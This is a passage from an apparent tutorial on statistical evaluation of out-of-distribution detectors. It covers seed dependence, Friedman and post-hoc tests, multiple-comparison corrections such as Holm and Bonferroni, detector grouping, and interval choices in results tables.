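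More seeds can give a very small p-value without broadening the conclusion. Anthony and colleagues trained 25 networks on skin lesions, using five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which divides the images into five parts and holds out each in turn. For Mahalanobis and for a density model called RealNVP, a Wilcoxon test on the loss of AUROC between similar and dissimilar ink colours gave p below 0.00001. This is strong evidence that the loss isn't due to chance in one training run. But the 25 networks aren't fully independent, because any two from the same round share three quarters of their training images, and all 25 were tested on the same ink marks.

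One of Anthony and colleagues' industrial benchmarks has only 16 outlier images, photographs of metal nuts with ink on them. Even with unlimited normal images, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random would have a standard error of about seven points, and running more seeds would not reduce it. The case for a general effect depends more on its appearance across seven benchmarks, and on the tests in which they recoloured the same marks, than on the p-value.

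For three or more detectors, the Friedman test ranks them within each block, which could be a network or a dataset, and checks whether their mean ranks differ more than chance would allow. With k detectors, n blocks and mean ranks $\bar{R}_j$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12n}{k(k+1)} \left( \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar{R}_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4} \right)$$

If three detectors have mean ranks of 1.33, 2.00 and 2.67 over six networks, the statistic is 5.33 and p is about 0.07.

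Krumpl and colleagues report a statistic of 467.97, which rules out that all 21 detectors are equally good. If the statistic, like their mean ranks, uses one ranking per network, its largest possible value is 56 × 20 = 1,120, reached when the detectors rank identically on every network. The reported value is 0.42 of that maximum, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.41 between two networks. This is somewhat higher than the correlation of roughly 0.25 that the variance shares gave for the scores themselves.

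### Correcting for many comparisons

A significant Friedman test doesn't identify which detectors differ, and testing every pair to find out can produce false positives. Twenty-two detectors form 231 pairs. If all were equally good and we tested each pair at the 5% level, we would expect about 12 false differences.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's version is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. Take four tests:

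| p-value | Uncorrected limit | Holm limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05 (pass) | 0.0125 (pass) | 0.0125 (pass) |
| 0.015 | 0.05 (pass) | 0.0167 (pass) | 0.0125 (fail) |
| 0.030 | 0.05 (pass) | 0.025 (fail) | 0.0125 (fail) |
| 0.200 | 0.05 (fail) | Not tested | 0.0125 (fail) |

The gap of 1.39 between SCALE and GRAM would be just significant if tested alone with uncorrelated ranks. The Nemenyi test, a common follow-up to Friedman's that corrects for comparing all pairs, requires a gap of about 4.2 ranks with 21 detectors and 56 networks. That test is cautious, but anyone who noticed this pair only after looking at all 210 should use some correction, though it isn't needed if this one comparison was planned in advance.

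Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report groups of detectors instead of a single winner. After a Friedman test, they use Conover's test to check whether each pair of detectors differs in rank by more than expected. They then link the pairs whose ranks don't differ significantly and find the largest groups in which every member is linked to every other. Their shortlist is the group that contains the detector with the best mean rank.

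A detector can belong to more than one group. Suppose A, B and C have mean ranks of 2.0, 2.8 and 3.6, and only gaps above 1.0 are significant. We can separate A from C, but not A from B or B from C, so the groups are A with B and B with C. Only the first group is a shortlist of possible winners. Being in the same group as the winner doesn't prove that a detector is equally good, because with few blocks almost every pair would be linked.

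Their main analysis tests each pair at 5% without a correction, so more pairs count as different and the groups are smaller. When they applied Holm's correction, every top group in their main results kept all its original members, though some could gain new ones. A detector's inclusion on their shortlists is therefore more reliable than its exclusion. The corrected groups are probably better for choosing which detectors to try, since testing one extra detector is a small loss compared with missing the best.

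Holm's correction doesn't address dependence between blocks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier define a block by its outlier dataset, source, training method and metric. They use two metrics, AURC and AUGRC, on the same detector scores, so each experiment enters the ranking twice with closely related results. Blocks with the same source and training method also share networks. The test treats all blocks as independent, so it is likely to find too many differences. Running it separately for each metric would remove the repetition across metrics, but blocks would still share networks.

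No correction for pairs accounts for choices researchers make earlier, such as which settings to report. Anthony and colleagues tried 3,795 settings for 40 detectors, about 95 per detector, and their main table gives the results for each detector's best setting. The intervals beside those results cover variation between seeds for the chosen setting but don't account for how it was chosen.

### A results table

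The differences between A and B on six networks and six outlier datasets can go into one table. The first row assumes that the average would vary across new sets of test images with a standard error of 0.1 points, which is also an invented value.

| What a repeat would redraw | Independent units | Method | A minus B (AUROC points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images only | Thousands of images per dataset | Resampling images | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
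| Outlier datasets | 6 datasets | Dataset averages, t | 3.0 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
| Training recipes | 6 networks | Network averages, t | 3.0 | −0.6 to 6.6 |
| Recipes and outlier datasets | 6 networks, 6 datasets | Mixed model | 3.0 | −0.9 to 6.9 |

The table omits the interval that treats the 36 results as independent, 1.6 to 4.4, because it doesn't correspond to any realistic repeat of the study. The table also has no interval for seeds alone because each recipe has only one training run, so differences between seeds can't be separated from differences between recipes.

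A developer who has already trained these six networks and expects only these outliers can use the first row and conclude that A is better on average. A developer who will keep the same networks but expects new kinds of outliers can use the second row and reach the same conclusion with less certainty. A paper that recommends A for other people's networks should use the last row, where the interval includes zero. It should report that A was better by 3 points in this study, and that six networks and six datasets are too few to say whether this would hold elsewhere.

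Based on the estimated variances, doubling the number of networks would lower the standard error in the last row from 1.70 to 1.38, while doubling the number of outlier datasets would lower it only to 1.56.
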